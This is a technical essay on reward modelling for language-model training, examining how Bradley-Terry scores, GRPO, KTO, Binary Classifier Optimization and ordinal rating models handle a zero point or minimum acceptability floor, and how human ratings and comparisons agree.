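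An agent that can end its task early faces this choice repeatedly. Suppose a coding agent needs four more steps to finish. Each step scores −0.2, finishing earns 1 and quitting earns 0. Continuing is worth 0.2, so the agent should finish. If every step scores 0.1 less, continuing is worth −0.2 and the agent should quit. Raising the score of every step could make it worthwhile to prolong the task.

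*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model part-way through a maths problem. A small network estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and the system stops when that chance falls below a fixed reward for abstaining. On the hard problems in OlympiadBench, Phi-3 normally gets 16% right. When the system abstained on 90% of attempts, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% under simpler abstention rules. The method works because 0 means a wrong answer and 1 a right one. Bradley-Terry scores have no such fixed points, so there would be no principled way to set the reward for abstaining.

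### Cut-offs, sums and limits

A developer who builds a training set by keeping the best response to each prompt doesn't need a zero point, but one who applies a single cut-off to all prompts does. In the earlier example, the two overdoses could score 5 and 4 and the two correct answers 1 and 0, or the other way round. A cut-off of 3 would keep only the overdoses in the first case and only the correct answers in the second.

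Developers also combine scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. If they simply add the scores, a shift in one quality's scores doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank, because every total moves by the same amount. But many developers first squash the scores so that no single one can dominate, and then the choice of zero point can change the ranking. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 2 and 1. The second row subtracts 4 from both helpfulness scores.

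| | Plain sum, A | Plain sum, B | Sum after logistic function, A | Sum after logistic function, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4 | 3 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Helpfulness shifted by −4 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The plain sum favours A both times, but the squashed sum switches from favouring B to favouring A. The logistic curve is steep near zero and nearly flat far from it, so moving the zero point changes how much each score difference affects the squashed sum. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues describe subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt before applying the function. Any shift then cancels, and where the curve is steep depends on the reference answer's quality.

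Limits on scores have the same problem. Constrained training can require a model's average harm score to stay below 0, but an arbitrary constant added to every score could make that rule permit everything or forbid everything.

### How training can discard a zero

Even if a developer collects absolute ratings, so that a 2 out of 10 means a bad response, training can still discard that information.

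Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get its advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If four responses are rated 1, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1.25, so the advantages are −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.75, and training makes the last response more likely. Ratings of 9, 9, 9 and 10 give the same advantages. Standard GRPO divides these advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is also the same for both groups. *GOPO* (2026) proposes going further and keeping only the ranking, so that the top response always gets +2 and the bottom one −2.

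There is a good case that subtracting a group's average does no harm. It shifts all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so training on the raw ratings would have the same optimal model. *RLP* (2025) gives an example of four samples whose rewards are all negative, and argues that a positive advantage for one of them is "not pathological", since it only means that the sample is less harmful than the others. If the model had to choose among those four, moving towards the best would be an improvement.

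But a chatbot can usually refuse, and a refusal might deserve a 5. If the group includes one, the ratings are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, the average is 2, and the advantages are −1, −1, −1, 0 and +3. Training then reinforces the refusal and not the least bad answer. So GRPO can take account of how good a refusal would be, provided that the model sometimes refuses. If it refuses 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight will contain no refusal, and in those groups training can still reinforce the least bad answer.

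The opposite mistake happens in the group rated 9, 9, 9 and 10, where training makes the three excellent responses rated 9 less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can get a negative advantage when a developer adds scores for other qualities to the score for correctness.

### Groups in which every response fails

When all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on training apart from any KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the starting model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of such groups as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size and each response independently has probability $p$ of being correct. With a 10% success rate and groups of eight, the share is 43%, and in nearly all of these groups every response is wrong.

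Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained a Llama model on maths problems, using a group of 16 attempts at each. Every attempt was wrong in about 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. The same may happen in safety training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts and began to learn only with 1,000. The paper suggests that too many groups had identical rewards, including groups in which every response was unsafe, but does not report how many.

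Giving wrong answers a penalty instead of 0 doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong. *Beyond Variance* (2026) points out that the group's average falls by the same amount as each reward, so the advantages are still zero.

One common remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample other prompts instead. This saves computation but loses the information that every response failed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends either discarding these groups or using a reward with a wider range of values. A wider range gives the group a learning signal, but it can bring back the problem with the group scored 1, 1, 1 and 2, because the least bad failure gets a positive advantage.

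Feng and colleagues penalise wrong answers in proportion to the model's confidence in them. On the MATH benchmark, this raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 54.1% to 56.6% for a Llama model and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a smaller Qwen model. However, they still subtract the group's average, so the penalty doesn't set a minimum standard. When every answer in a group is wrong, the least confident ones get positive advantages. This encourages the model to try something different, which is useful in maths, where a checker will reward the right answer once the model finds it.

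*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets a zero point by subtracting from each rating either the group's average or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 5, ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 2 give advantages of −4, −4, −4 and −3, so training makes all four responses less likely. Ratings of 9, 9, 9 and 10 give the same advantages as subtracting the average alone, so training still favors the 10 over the 9s.

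To test the method, Garg and colleagues trained a language model to judge which of two solutions to a coding or maths problem was correct. In one batch from early in ordinary GRPO training, 18% of the model's attempts were failures with positive advantages. The threshold prevents this by construction, but its effect on accuracy was small and mixed:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | With threshold |
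|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

These results suggest the threshold is a modest trade of accuracy on familiar problems for accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They don't show how well it would keep a chatbot from giving unacceptable answers. Making four bad responses less likely makes everything else the model might write more likely, including other bad responses. The method also needs a reward with a threshold that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Garg and colleagues could use zero because they knew which solution was correct and had designed the rewards so that wrong judgments scored below zero.

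### A floor needs data and a rule

A developer with perfect absolute ratings can still have a system that enforces no minimum standard. Given responses rated 1, 1, 1 and 2, best-of-N returns the 2 because its rule always returns a response. A developer who adds the rule "show nothing that scores below zero" to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model has the opposite problem, because comparisons don't determine where zero is. To keep the overdose from the parent, the data must mark it as unacceptable and the system must have a rule that uses that label.

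## Training on ratings of single responses

A developer can find out whether an answer is acceptable by asking an annotator about that answer alone. If two answers both recommend an overdose, one clearly worded and one muddled, comparing them shows only which one the annotator prefers. An annotator who marks the clearly worded answer "reject" records that it is unacceptable. Developers collect such judgments in several formats, some of which have no point that could mark the minimum acceptable rating.

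### What annotators see and record

In the simplest format, an annotator reads a prompt and one response and labels the response "accept" or "reject", as chatbot users do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The boundary between the labels is the obvious threshold for acceptability, though a user's thumbs-down might mean that the response was dangerous or just too long.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which at least three people graded each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using a Likert scale of ordered grades from 0 to 4. Annotators saw two responses to the same prompt and graded one after the other, which the team thought made the grades better calibrated. Each response still has its own grades, so two terrible responses can both get 0, but a poor response may look better than it is next to a much worse one.

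A grade of 2 out of 4 could mean "just good enough" or "not quite good enough", so the developer has to choose the lowest acceptable grade, preferably before annotators start. Some attributes, such as verbosity, have no such grade, because a 4 for verbosity means only that the response is long.

*UltraFeedback*, another widely used dataset, uses GPT-4 instead of human annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes it as about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and follows its method of scoring qualities such as instruction-following, truthfulness and helpfulness separately. A low truthfulness score could mark a response as unacceptable, but someone again has to choose the cutoff.

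| Format | What the annotator sees | What the dataset records | Possible floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | A prompt and one response | One of two labels | The boundary between the labels |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness | A prompt and two responses | A grade from 0 to 4 for each | A grade the developer chooses |
| HelpSteer2 correctness | The same | A grade, plus checkboxes for faults such as incorrect information | A grade, or a ticked box |
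| HelpSteer2 complexity and verbosity | The same | A grade from 0 to 4 for each | None |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 reads the prompt and responses | A score for each quality | A score the developer chooses |

The HelpSteer2 guidelines also include a pass/fail judgment on safety, the clearest minimum standard in the scheme. But the reward model has five outputs, one for each graded attribute, and none for safety.

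Developers can also collect information about whether a response is acceptable and then discard it. To train a chatbot with DPO, the HelpSteer2 team kept only which response in each pair had the higher helpfulness grade. A pair graded 1 and 0 then produces the same kind of record as a pair graded 4 and 3.

### Squared-error regression

The HelpSteer2 reward model learns to predict the grades themselves. For a response with grade $s$ on some attribute, the loss is

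$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

If annotators give the overdose a 0, the loss is 0 for a prediction of 0 and 9 for a prediction of 3. Adding a constant to every score changes the loss, so the ratings determine the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore compare regression scores, but not Bradley-Terry scores, across prompts. This holds as long as annotators use the scale in the same way for every prompt.

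Squared error treats the steps of the scale as equal. If 2 is the lowest acceptable grade, mistaking a 1 for a 2 accepts a bad response, while mistaking a 3 for a 4 does little harm, yet both mistakes add 1 to the loss.

Another problem is that the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average grade. A response that half of annotators grade 0 and half grade 4 gets a 2, just like a response that everyone grades 2. HelpSteer2 mostly avoids such splits because the team filtered grades much as it filtered comparisons, keeping the three that agreed most. This makes the data cleaner but can remove the most important judgment. If four annotators grade the overdose response 4 for its clarity and a pharmacist grades it 0, the filter removes the pharmacist's grade.

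### An ordinal model with cut-points

An ordinal model doesn't assume equal steps, because it learns where each grade begins. It gives each response a score $r$ and each grade $k$ above the lowest a cut-point $t_k$, so that

$$P(\text{rating} \ge k) = \sigma(r - t_k)$$

The cut-points rise with $k$, since higher grades are harder to reach. The chance of getting exactly grade $k$ is the chance of reaching it minus the chance of reaching the next one:

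$$P(\text{rating} = k) = \sigma(r - t_k) - \sigma(r - t_{k+1})$$

The first term is 1 for the lowest grade, and the second term is 0 for the highest. The loss is the negative log probability of the grade the annotator gave. Training adjusts the scores and cut-points together.

Adding 7 to every score and every cut-point leaves their differences unchanged, because $(r+7) - (t_k+7) = r - t_k$, so the scores alone still have an arbitrary zero. But the ratings determine $r - t_k$, which measures how far a response lies above the start of grade $k$. If 2 is the lowest acceptable grade, $r - t_2$ is a score with a meaningful zero, because it is positive when an annotator is more likely than not to grade the response acceptable.

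Suppose training gives cut-points of 0, 2, 3 and 5 for grades 1 to 4, and these scores for the two overdoses and the two correct answers to an ordinary question:

| Response | $r$ | $r - t_2$ | Chance of a 2 or higher | Chance of a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose, clear | −1 | −3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overdose, muddled | −2 | −4 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Correct, clearer | 5 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Correct, less clear | 4 | 2 | 88% | 27% |

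The clearer response scores 1 point higher in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model with these scores would predict a 73% preference for it each time. The ratings distinguish the pairs because the overdoses fall below the cut-point and the correct answers fall above it. If the developer later decides that only a 3 is good enough, they can subtract $t_3$ instead of $t_2$ without retraining. The correct answers then score 2 and 1.

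Locating a cut-point requires ratings on both sides of it. If no annotator gave less than a 2, training could keep lowering $t_2$ and the loss would keep falling. Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4, so the dataset probably has few badly incoherent responses from which to learn a low cut-point. The simple version of the model also uses the same cut-points for every annotator and prompt, even though one annotator may give a 2 to a response that another would give a 3.

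### KTO

With only two grades, the ordinal model has one cut-point and becomes an ordinary accept/reject classifier. A developer could use this classifier as a reward model, but some methods train the language model directly on the labels instead.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The data consist of prompts, single responses and a label for each response, "desirable" or "undesirable". As in DPO, the score comes from how much training has changed the response's probability:

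$$u(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

With equal weights on both labels, the losses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{desirable:}\quad & 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(u - z_0)\big)\\
\text{undesirable:}\quad & 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - u)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Training pushes $u$ above $z_0$ for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones. In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model, which is the average of $u$ over the trained model's own responses. Sampling enough responses to compute this would be slow, so KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, averages $u$ over these mismatched pairs, and uses 0 if the average is negative.

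The reference point $z_0$ discourages the model from raising the probability of a desirable response through changes that also move it far from the starting model overall, because such changes raise $z_0$ too and the loss barely falls. Without $z_0$, accuracy dropped from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on the reasoning benchmark BBH. The reference point is therefore useful for training, but it measures how far the model has moved, and a response can be above it and still be unacceptable.

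With KTO, developers can train good chatbots without comparisons. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues used only one response to each prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers above the dataset's own in 63% of cases, compared with 60% for DPO on the full comparisons. The margins of error overlap, but KTO did about as well as DPO with much less data. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the method to diffusion language models.

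Developers can also give the two labels different weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues use equal weights in most of their experiments. They recommend giving desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. But they suggest giving undesirable examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic answers, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing excellent ones.

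### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from an ordinary classifier whose score is $\beta u$. They show that training it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels also teaches the model to rank responses. If a thumbs-up response scores $a$ and a thumbs-down response scores $b$, the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(a-b)$, or $\log(1+e^{b-a})$. The classifier's loss on the two responses is

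$$
\begin{aligned}
-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b) &= \log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big]\\
&= \log\big[1 + e^{-a} + e^{b} + e^{b-a}\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The classifier loss is always larger than the DPO loss because it includes the extra terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$. A low classifier loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss.

Subtracting a constant $\delta$ from both scores changes only the extra terms, not the DPO loss, and those terms are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between $a$ and $b$. The method therefore sets $\delta$ halfway between the average scores of all thumbs-up and all thumbs-down responses and uses it as the zero point. This is much better than centring each pair at zero, because two overdoses with thumbs-down labels can both fall below $\delta$. But $\delta$ still depends on the data, so adding terrible responses with very low scores would lower it even if the standard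 for a thumbs-up stayed the same.

Jung and colleagues criticise KTO for not letting its reference point go below 0. They argue that the average score of responses in the data has to fall as the model moves away from its starting point, so a reference point that stays at 0 hinders learning.

KTO learns little from responses with extreme scores. Suppose a response recommending an overdose is labelled "undesirable" but its $\beta u$ is 4 points above the reference point. KTO's gradient for it is proportional to $\sigma(4)\sigma(-4)$, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a response at the reference point. With Binary Classifier Optimization the factor is $\sigma(4)$, or about 0.98, compared with 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's small updates useful because a label that strongly contradicts the model may be a mistake, but they acknowledge that KTO may ignore hard examples that it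 needs. KTO seems poorly suited to enforcing a floor on acceptability, because it gives the weakest correction for the unacceptable responses that the model has come to favour most.

In tests on HelpSteer2 with GPT-4o as the judge, Binary Classifier Optimization beat DPO for all four language models, while KTO beat DPO only for the smaller ones. The researchers labeled responses with a helpfulness grade of 4 as thumbs-up and all others as thumbs-down. The average grade is about 2.9, so even a response graded 3, slightly above average, got a thumbs-down. This cut-off may be useful for training an excellent chatbot, but it doesn't mark the minimum acceptable quality.

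An earlier version of the paper describes another problem with cut-offs. When the team gave a thumbs-up only to *UltraFeedback* responses with a helpfulness score of 5, some kinds of task got far fewer thumbs-ups than others, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples differed in their prompts as well as in the quality of their responses. Reweighting the examples to even out the prompts, together with the shift by $\delta$, raised the model's win rate against GPT-3.5 from 12% to 16%.

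Neither method produces a good acceptability score for new responses. Both use $u$, and training can't lower $u$ for every response to a prompt, which is also a weakness of DPO's score. Labels that mark many overdose answers as undesirable may well teach the model to refuse or to give the right dose. But to check a particular answer before showing it to the parent, a developer would do better to train a separate classifier on the same labels.

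### Labels that no annotator gave

Many researchers who test these methods have only comparison data, so they label the preferred response in each pair "good" and the other "bad". Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in most of their experiments and called it "a naive assumption".

Converting preference pairs into single-response labels assumes that the preferred response is acceptable and the rejected one is not, which the comparison doesn't establish. An answer that clearly recommends an overdose is labeled desirable because it beat a muddled one, and the less clear of two correct answers is labeled undesirable. KTO's strong results on converted data show that the assumption often does little harm on average, probably because preferred responses tend to be better than rejected ones across a whole dataset. But good average results don't make the assumption safe for pairs in which both responses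 are dangerous.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues encountered a similar problem in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, which trains models to suit individual users. Their method treats a user's own data as positive examples and other users' data as negative ones. But other users' responses also contain knowledge that everyone needs, so the method has to correct for penalising that knowledge.

### A probability for every rating

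*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which represents a response's absolute quality by predicting a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Unlike the cut-point model, it has no single underlying score, so it can give high probability to both 2 and 8 and little to the ratings in between.

The scorer is a language model prompted to rate a response from 1 to 9, where 1–3 is bad, 4–6 is normal and 7–9 is good. The system takes the model's probability for each of these digits as the next token and rescales the nine probabilities to add up to 1. The score is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities.

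The basic version trains on ordinary comparisons. If $p_c(s)$ and $p_r(s)$ are the probabilities of rating $s$ for the chosen and rejected responses, the chance that the chosen one gets the higher rating is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{j=1}^{s-1} p_r(j)$$

Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of being rated 8 and a 40% chance of being rated 5, and the rejected one is equally likely to be rated 6 or 3. An 8 is always higher than the rejected response's rating, and a 5 is higher half the time, so the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

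Although the ratings have names, this loss still uses only the comparison between the two responses. The paper proves that moving probability to a higher rating for the chosen response, or to a lower one for the rejected response, never increases the loss. On the painkiller pair, training would push the rating of the clear overdose towards 9. If the model still scores overdoses low, the reason must be the prompt, what the language model already knew, or other training pairs.

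In the paper, each response also has a label of good, normal or bad, which ties its rating to quality. The loss counts only the probability assigned to ratings in the matching part of the scale. When both responses are bad, as with the two overdoses, the chosen one must still get the higher rating, but both ratings must be between 1 and 3. A comparison alone can't record both that A is better than B and that neither is acceptable.

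This rule needs an adjustment when the labels differ. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is bad, every combination of a rating from 7 to 9 with a rating from 1 to 3 counts equally, so training does not favor a 9 over a 7. The paper therefore enlarges the set of combinations that count, so that widening the gap between the two ratings lowers the loss again. The full method is called Region Flooding Tuning.

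Most of the labels came from GPT-4o, which scored each response on several qualities. The team averaged these scores and divided the averages into three bands, so a high score on one quality could make up for a low score on another. For maths and coding problems, they checked the answers and relabelled wrong ones as bad. For role-play conversations, six human experts assigned the labels, and at least two had to agree.

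### What the labels changed

The labels hardly affected how well the model ranked responses. For the 32-billion-parameter version, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 68.5% to 68.9%. On a fourth, RewardBench, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, lowering the average across all four from 74.2% to 73.9%. The paper's preferred average excludes RewardBench because of known contamination. Noise in the GPT-4o labels may have made results on some benchmarks worse, according to the paper.

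These tests would miss most of the benefit of a better zero point. If the labels lowered the clear overdose response's score from 8 to 3 and the muddled one's from 6 to 1, the ranking and the accuracy would stay the same. Moving the boundaries between bad, normal and good also barely affected average accuracy.

The scores themselves changed more. Experts picked 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. Without quality labels in training, the model generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. With the labels, it scored the good ones in the 7–9 range and the bad ones in the 1–3 range. This is encouraging, but clear cases are the easiest to score. A floor also has to handle responses near the boundary, which the experts left out.

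Three examples in the paper show the difference from Bradley-Terry scores well:

| Answer | Bradley-Terry | Ratings model, no labels | Ratings model, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a rectangle, correct | 0.03 | 7.04 | 8.06 |
| Area of a rectangle, wrong | −2.70 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Rule for exponents, correct | −0.96 | 7.85 | 8.03 |
| Rule for exponents, wrong | −0.39 | 3.84 | 2.05 |
| English grammar, correct and preferred | 0.24 | 8.08 | 8.81 |
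| English grammar, correct but not preferred | −1.12 | 6.76 | 8.14 |

No cut-off on the Bradley-Terry scores separates correct answers from wrong ones, since a correct grammar answer gets −1.12 and a wrong answer about exponents gets −0.39. Any cut-off between 4 and 6 separates them in both versions of the ratings model. The labels also raised the less popular grammar answer's score from 6.76 to 8.14, close to the preferred answer's score, which makes sense because both are correct. The three examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens.

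The paper also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of many judgments, about 80% of them are right. With the three quality bands, the average mismatch on RewardBench fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But GPT-4o helped produce both the training labels and the test labels, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning GPT-4o's standards.

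A developer who wants a floor should probably use the probability of each rating instead of the average. A response with equal chances of a 2 and an 8 averages 5, which counts as normal, but has a 50% chance of being bad. Adding up the probabilities of ratings from 4 to 9 would show this. The paper suggests subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the average, but leaves that for future work.

The role-play test offers better evidence about unacceptable responses because human experts supplied its training labels. It has 500 questions with five to ten responses each, and one of its measures is how often the top-scoring response is not bad. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this was 54.3% of questions with Bradley-Terry training, 56.1% with the ratings model and 59.3% after adding quality labels. Even the best version therefore scored a bad response highest on about 41% of questions. Some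 of those questions may have had only bad responses, in which case the right decision was to reject them all. The reported results do not include how many of the bad top-scoring responses scored below 4, where a score floor would have rejected them.

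## How far ratings and comparisons agree, within and between annotators

Ratings can supply the zero point that comparisons lack, so a developer might collect both, using comparisons to learn which responses are better and ratings to learn which are good enough. This works well only if ratings and comparisons mostly agree about which response is better, and if a rating means much the same thing regardless of which annotator gives it and what they have just read.

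### When different people rate and compare

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the response rated higher in a pair is also preferred when the two are compared directly. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better response in each pair. A smaller human test used 500 pairs and 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen workers rated single responses and the other 13 compared pairs.

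The team then turned the ratings into comparisons. If A got a 5 and B a 4, the ratings favoured A, and if both got a 5, the result was "equal". These converted ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5.

That sounds as though the two formats contradict each other most of the time. But these figures count every mismatch, including those where one format gave "equal" and the other gave a winner:

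| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Many of the mismatches in the middle row come from how each format produces a tie. About 80% of responses got ratings above 4, so two responses often had the same rating although nobody had judged them equal. Annotators comparing two responses could choose "Equally Good/Bad" but were asked to do so sparingly. GPT-3.5 didn't have that option, so the team showed it each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if its choice changed with the order, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. This is better evidence that GPT-3.5 was an unreliable judge than that the responses were equally good.

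Opposite winners are more worrying. When ratings and comparisons both gave a winner for a pair, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Coin flips would differ 50% of the time.

But people also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this by checking one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting a mismatch as half an agreement if only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring people's ratings against their comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 plus half of 45.0, or 63.1%. So most of the 59.4% disagreement could be ordinary disagreement between workers. The format probably has some effect too, and the two figures aren't quite comparable, because one worker's answer is noisier than the combined answer of three.

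One of the paper's examples suggests what that effect might be. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both responses broke them. Workers who rated the responses separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly citing the broken rules. Of the three workers who compared them, two preferred the second, one of them because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". The raters were checking each response against the instructions, while at least one of the workers comparing them was judging which was more interesting, though both had failed. A single example can't show how common this is, but a floor is meant for cases like this one.

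### Each format favours its own models

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating each one. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

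| | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Whether the judging used ratings or comparisons, the reward model trained on the same format raised the win rate more, although its 0.7-point lead in the last column is too small to mean much alone. The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different network as the reward model. When GPT-3.5 judged by comparisons, the win rate was 47.3% with the reward model trained on comparisons and 43.9% with the one trained on ratings. When it judged by ratings, the win rate was 47.7% with the model trained on ratings and 42.0% with the one trained on comparisons.

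The pattern remained when the team converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the judgments themselves must differ. In the tests with GPT-3.5 as judge, the reward models may have learned its tendencies in each format, but that can't explain the human results. A developer who tests only with comparisons is therefore likely to conclude that comparisons make better training data.

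### When the same people do both

In the HelpSteer2 project, ratings and comparisons agreed much more closely. Wang and colleagues had each annotator look at two responses side by side, rate both from 0 to 4, and then say which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90. When the preference was strong, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases.

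Even so, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent winner in the comparisons. Converting ratings into comparisons turns all of these pairs into ties, which may be why the team got poor results when they trained Bradley-Terry models on converted ratings.

Several differences between the two projects could explain the contrast. The HelpSteer2 annotators gave both ratings and preferences, and someone who has just given A a 4 and B a 2 is unlikely to say that B is better. Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format. The HelpSteer2 annotators also saw both responses while rating them. This may matter a great deal, because when Bansal and colleagues collected side-by-side ratings on the same scale, these disagreed with ratings of single responses on 58% of 500 pairs.

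Filtering also made the HelpSteer2 data look more consistent. Agreement between annotators' preferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the team removed outlying judgments and the most divided pairs. The correlation of 0.90 comes from the filtered data. Correlation is also less sensitive to small discrepancies. Two equal ratings followed by a slight preference hardly lower it, but the other study would count them as a complete mismatch.

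The HelpSteer2 result shows that annotators can rate and compare consistently when they do both tasks together. It is much weaker evidence about how annotators rate responses they see alone.

### A contest that could not test a floor

Because HelpSteer2 has ratings and comparisons of the same responses, Wang and colleagues could compare regression and Bradley-Terry training fairly. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. These are the results from 2024:

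| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, with strong preferences weighted more | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with the second stage's weight changes extrapolated | 94.1% |

The best regression and Bradley-Terry models were about equally accurate, and combining the two did slightly better. The combined model topped the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

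But the combination moved scores off the original scale. The regression model's scores usually fall between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful". The most accurate model was that regression model further trained on comparisons, and its scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65. A developer who kept a cut-off of 3 would reject every response in the benchmark.

RewardBench can't detect this problem because it only checks whether the better response scores higher. Testing a floor requires single responses that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The developer can then count the unacceptable responses that pass and the acceptable ones that fail. Quality labels had the opposite effect on the ordinal rating model, improving its scale but hardly changing its accuracy.

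### How absolute are absolute ratings?

An annotator who sees only one response may still compare it with others, such as those they read a few minutes earlier. Psychologists have studied this problem using simple stimuli, like tones, whose true values they know exactly.

In *Relativity in Human Judgment*, Laming (2025) describes a 1952 experiment in which people heard tones one at a time and identified each by number. They made no mistakes with up to four different pitches, but errors increased as more were added, and people never did better than the equivalent of identifying about five pitches perfectly. Yet Laming estimates that people who hear two tones in the same trial could tell apart about 2,000 steps over the same range. Comparisons can therefore be far more sensitive than judgments of one item at a time.

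People also tend to judge a tone as closer to the previous one than it really is, and as further from the tones before that. Laming argued in 1984 that, with few exceptions, people judge sensations relative to their immediate context. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) built a model in which people use only the difference from the previous stimulus and the feedback on that stimulus. The model has no long-term memory of absolute magnitudes, but it reproduces both the limit on identification and these effects of order.

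Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016) present evidence against this account in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, and some rival models assume that people compare each stimulus with examples stored in memory. The dispute matters for reward data because annotators can hold a standard steady through a long batch if they can remember the examples from their training. If they can only compare each response with the last one, their standard will depend on the order of the batch.

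Laming mentions two exceptions to the limit of five, colour and angle, which seem to have natural reference points. A safe dose of a painkiller is also a reference point, so a pharmacist can reject an overdose whatever they have just read. "Helpful" has no such reference point, so annotators' minimum standards are probably steadier for factual errors than for general quality.

### How the rest of the batch changes a rating

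The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory describes how context affects ratings. As *Being paid relatively well most of the time* sets it out, the rating of item $i$ is a weighted average of two numbers:

$$J_i = w R_i + (1-w) F_i$$

$R_i$ is the item's position in the range, with 0 for the worst item in the batch and 1 for the best. $F_i$ is its rank, rescaled the same way, so the second-worst of five items gets 0.25. The weight $w$ sets how much the range matters compared with the rank.

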